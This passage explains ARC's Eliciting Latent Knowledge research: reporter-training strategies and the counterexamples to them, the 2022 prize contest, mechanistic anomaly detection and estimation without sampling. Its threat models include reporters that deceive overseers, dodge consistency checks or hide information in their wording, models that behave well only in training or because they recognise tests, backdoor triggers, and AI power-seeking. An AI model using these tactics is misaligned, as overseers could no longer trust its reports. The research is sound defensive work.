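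However, it can become clear what people will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose the robber rigs the camera at minute two so that it will always show the diamond, and plans to steal the diamond at minute eight if nobody will be able to tell. At minute two the theft is still uncertain, but a viewer will certainly think the diamond is safe. A reporter could say "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that a viewer will think so. It can then answer six minutes before an honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training can favour it.

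Christiano and colleagues also proposed penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. The human simulator would receive a larger penalty than a translator because it works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way, while a translator fits only one. For example, a translator might detect a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that arranged its nodes differently. The justification resembles that of the two-headed scheme, because a translator that fits only one predictor also helps to describe that predictor.

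A human simulator can get around this by memorising a description of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against the description and gives a nonsensical answer if they differ. It then works with exactly one predictor, which earns it the best possible score, and the check takes little time. The description it has to store can be short even for a huge predictor. A simulation based on a few physical laws might have a billion nodes and take 50,000 units to describe. With this description included, the human simulator would need 1,050,000 units, compared with ten million for the translator. A real predictor would also need a description of the starting conditions, including the people in them. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would save the penalty, but they didn't consider the question completely settled.

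### Comparing answers across cases

People could also look for inconsistencies between a reporter's answers in different cases. For example, a human simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical case where the signs are hidden.

Less obvious inconsistencies show up in statistics. Suppose the vault stops a robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. When the vault repeatedly reads a certain place in memory, the chance of tampering rises to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people haven't. In the cases with the memory pattern:

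- The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and the two are independent.
- The human simulator gets footage of a safe diamond about half the time. People consider the two explanations equally likely, so it reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in about 25%, but hardly ever both. If they were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases.

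Trainers could penalise this negative correlation, which comes from inferring causes from the footage. A reporter could still search for correlations that would expose it and adjust its answers to cancel them. This would require identifying where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of those errors, and running it would add relatively little computation if the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model.

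Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They called their argument that cheating could also take little computation "very far from watertight". A result from complexity theory is somewhat encouraging: a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because neither prover sees the other's questions. A reporter faces a similar difficulty if it has no information about which other cases people will compare with the current one.

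### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of examining why a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator meets this expectation because some structure in the predictor tracks the diamond, while the human simulator meets it because it looks for explanations that people would find consistent. A reporter that cheats on the checks would meet it by reasoning about what the trainers expect.

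They used "reason" to mean roughly a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run everything on many inputs and look at the results. A better explanation might be that two neurons, one for the diamond's presence at ten minutes and one for its presence at eleven, are strongly connected.

Training could search for a reporter together with the reason for its consistency, and score both. They suggested three ways to score the reason:

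- Prefer simpler reasons. The simulator's reason should be longer, because it has to explain the patterns in the footage and then show how those patterns make the answers consistent.
- Prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor, not the reporter.
- Treat the reason as evidence that the reporter correctly matches two descriptions of the same reality, the predictor's and the human's. Suppose the initial odds of this are one to a million, and the reason is a billion times as likely to turn up if it is true as it is for a random reporter. The odds become 1,000 to one in favour. The human simulator should do badly here, because its search for consistent explanations already accounts for its consistency.

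They could not yet define "reason" precisely and expected to meet many of the philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years. They hoped those problems would be easier to approach with two specific reporters to tell apart.

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that would favour the direct translator. After trying these penalties, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. But the counterexamples mostly rely on the same thing, a predictor so large that translating it is more demanding than simulating a person.

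### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all its published counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising new one. In the first round, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight people. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 proposals won $5,000 to $20,000 each and 24 others received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a final total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and ARC published counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

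The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The direct translator's answers should be more useful because they describe what the predictor has worked out. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words. Even if trainers prevent this, it may still be able to hide information in its answers about things nobody has observed, such as events on the far side of the Moon.

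Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives similar answers for the last two attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objected that trainers can measure only how much the predictor's internal state changes, and a small change there may correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning.

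Other winners proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors and adjusting the reporter slightly for each one. The direct translator might be the simplest reporter for the weakest predictor and then need only small changes at each step. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hope for something like this. Its counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second way of modelling the world. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the direct translator needs a complete new translation for it, and simulating a human for that part may be simpler.

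Some proposals tried to detect a human simulator by looking for the model of people inside it. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could contain a scrambled version of that model. Many consider it plausible that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals.

One entrant suggested training many reporters and looking for the unusual ones, assuming that direct translators would be rare. The reply was that the human simulator has exponentially many variants, each possibly more likely than the direct translator. Choosing a reporter after training avoids rewarding it for fooling the test, but people still need a test that works.

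### Objections to the worst-case standard

Many machine learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that alignment theory has poor feedback and too weak a connection to real risks. They partly shared this concern, but replied that they work only with strategies and counterexamples they believe they can make precise, and treat it as a failure when they can't. They added that every counterexample can be traced back to a situation where a powerful AI deliberately takes power from humanity. This reply addresses the complaint about feedback better than the one about relevance, since a precisely described predictor may still be unlike anything that training produces.

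Optimists usually expected either that ELK would turn out to be easy in practice, or that weaker AIs would help solve alignment before the problem became serious. Christiano and colleagues thought both were possible but didn't want to depend on them. They argued that looking for a worst-case solution would also show what to measure, and would produce methods to try if the easy ones failed.

In practice, they would combine the losing strategies by training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably do so by giving the answer a human would, so an alarm that a human would not have raised deserves attention. This method stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. They also expected it to fail for large models that had learned to plan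 for themselves.

In December 2022, a critic argued to Christiano that alignment research gets too little feedback because its concepts are too abstract. The critic also thought that an AI able to keep notes could store knowledge outside its weights, where tools for reading the weights would miss it. Christiano replied that researchers can test whether they understand a model's internals while models are still too weak to be dangerous. He agreed in principle that a model with even a simple notepad could take power without representing internally that it was doing so. The ELK text had suggested partly addressing this by applying elicitation separately to the algorithms a model runs in its notes.

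Christiano later came to agree partly with his critics about the balance between theory and science. In *returning to arc* (2026), he wrote that in 2016 he had undervalued scientific understanding of AI systems. He now thought that building this understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with some effort left for fundamentally new methods.

### Heuristic arguments and mechanistic anomaly detection

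The Alignment Research Center's next plan was to detect tampering by explaining the predictor's forecasts, without choosing between two reporters. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) starts with cases where the diamond looks safe and is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, π, of why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond in these cases. For example, π might be that the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new forecast shows a diamond, they check whether π explains that forecast too.

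If a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, π no longer applies, because the original arrangement of atoms didn't stay in place. This is true even if the fake is a perfect replica. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms, whereas the swap was a very large disturbance that happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

Mark Xu told Filan in 2023 that the method looks for unusual reasoning when people can't measure what is wrong with the result. It requires no translation into human concepts, but it depends on the original cases being free of tampering. It could also raise false alarms, since moving the diamond to clean it might break π too.

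The same test might catch an AI that gives good answers only because it wants to survive training, because a different mechanism would produce its answers once it saw a chance to pursue its own goals. People could then shut it down and retrain it, although even a temporary shutdown could sometimes be catastrophic.

ARC didn't expect to prove that a complex predictor keeps diamonds in place, so it needed a weaker form of explanation. It had proposed one, the heuristic argument, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Someone using a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are unrelated until a connection is pointed out, then revises the estimate. If two conditions each hold for 10% of inputs, the first estimate is that both hold for 1%. If each condition turns out to guarantee the other, the estimate rises to 10%. In the vault example, millions of unrelated pixels would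 form a steady picture of a diamond only by an extraordinary coincidence, so an explanation has to supply the connections that make the picture likely.

ARC still had to define such explanations, work out how to use them on a new case, and find them for real models. It thought there was a good chance that the last step would be impossible. As a simpler test, it suggested training a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, then trying to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

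Existing methods for finding outliers in a model's internal activity may not be enough because, according to the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, they treat every direction in that activity as equally important, though some affect the output much more than others. ARC hoped to use an explanation to find the features that matter and look for outliers among those. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors on language models and concluded that the detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses but needed to improve for high-stakes ones.

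### Predicting behaviour without sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself the more measurable goal of outperforming random sampling (Alignment Research Center, *Competing with sampling*, 2025). Suppose a detector outputs 1 when an AI's action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers want to estimate how often it outputs 1, then train the AI until this almost never happens. If the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

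ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, performs at least as well as sampling does in the same time. "Mechanistic" means roughly that the estimator reasons from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is zero. Somebody then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 known cases out of 1,048,576 possible inputs and estimate about 0.0001, unless an explanation supported a higher figure. The difference matters if an AI behaves well in tests because it recognises them.

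These explanations don't have to make sense to people, because an algorithm would process them. One could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC hopes that building the explanation during training would only roughly double the computation needed.

The first results concern simple networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running the network on any particular input. It refines a method that ARC introduced in 2022. Random networks haven't learned anything, so this result doesn't test whether the method can deal with knowledge learned in training. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve these estimates.

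Anomaly detection has received less attention. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an Alignment Research Center staff member, speaking for himself, called it optional and "mostly on the back burner". He wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. A former ARC researcher raised the related problem that it is always somewhat unclear when an explanation is good enough. ARC therefore planned to judge explanations by whether they helped to detect anomalies or estimate the probability of rare events.

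Scrambled programs, which defeated some of the 2022 proposals, are also a problem for this plan. If training could scramble a model's weights in the same way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC wants to avoid this by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. The staff member acknowledged that ARC didn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He thought continued failure to produce one would be a serious warning sign.

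In *returning to arc*, written when he came back to lead ARC, Christiano described the plan as two bets. He thought it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is tractable. He said ARC had done little recent work on using explanations to detect anomalies because finding the explanations would probably be harder.

He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and saw ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI made its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 50% was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at all, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. He thought that if the plan failed, ARC had a significant chance of finding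 out within six to twelve months.
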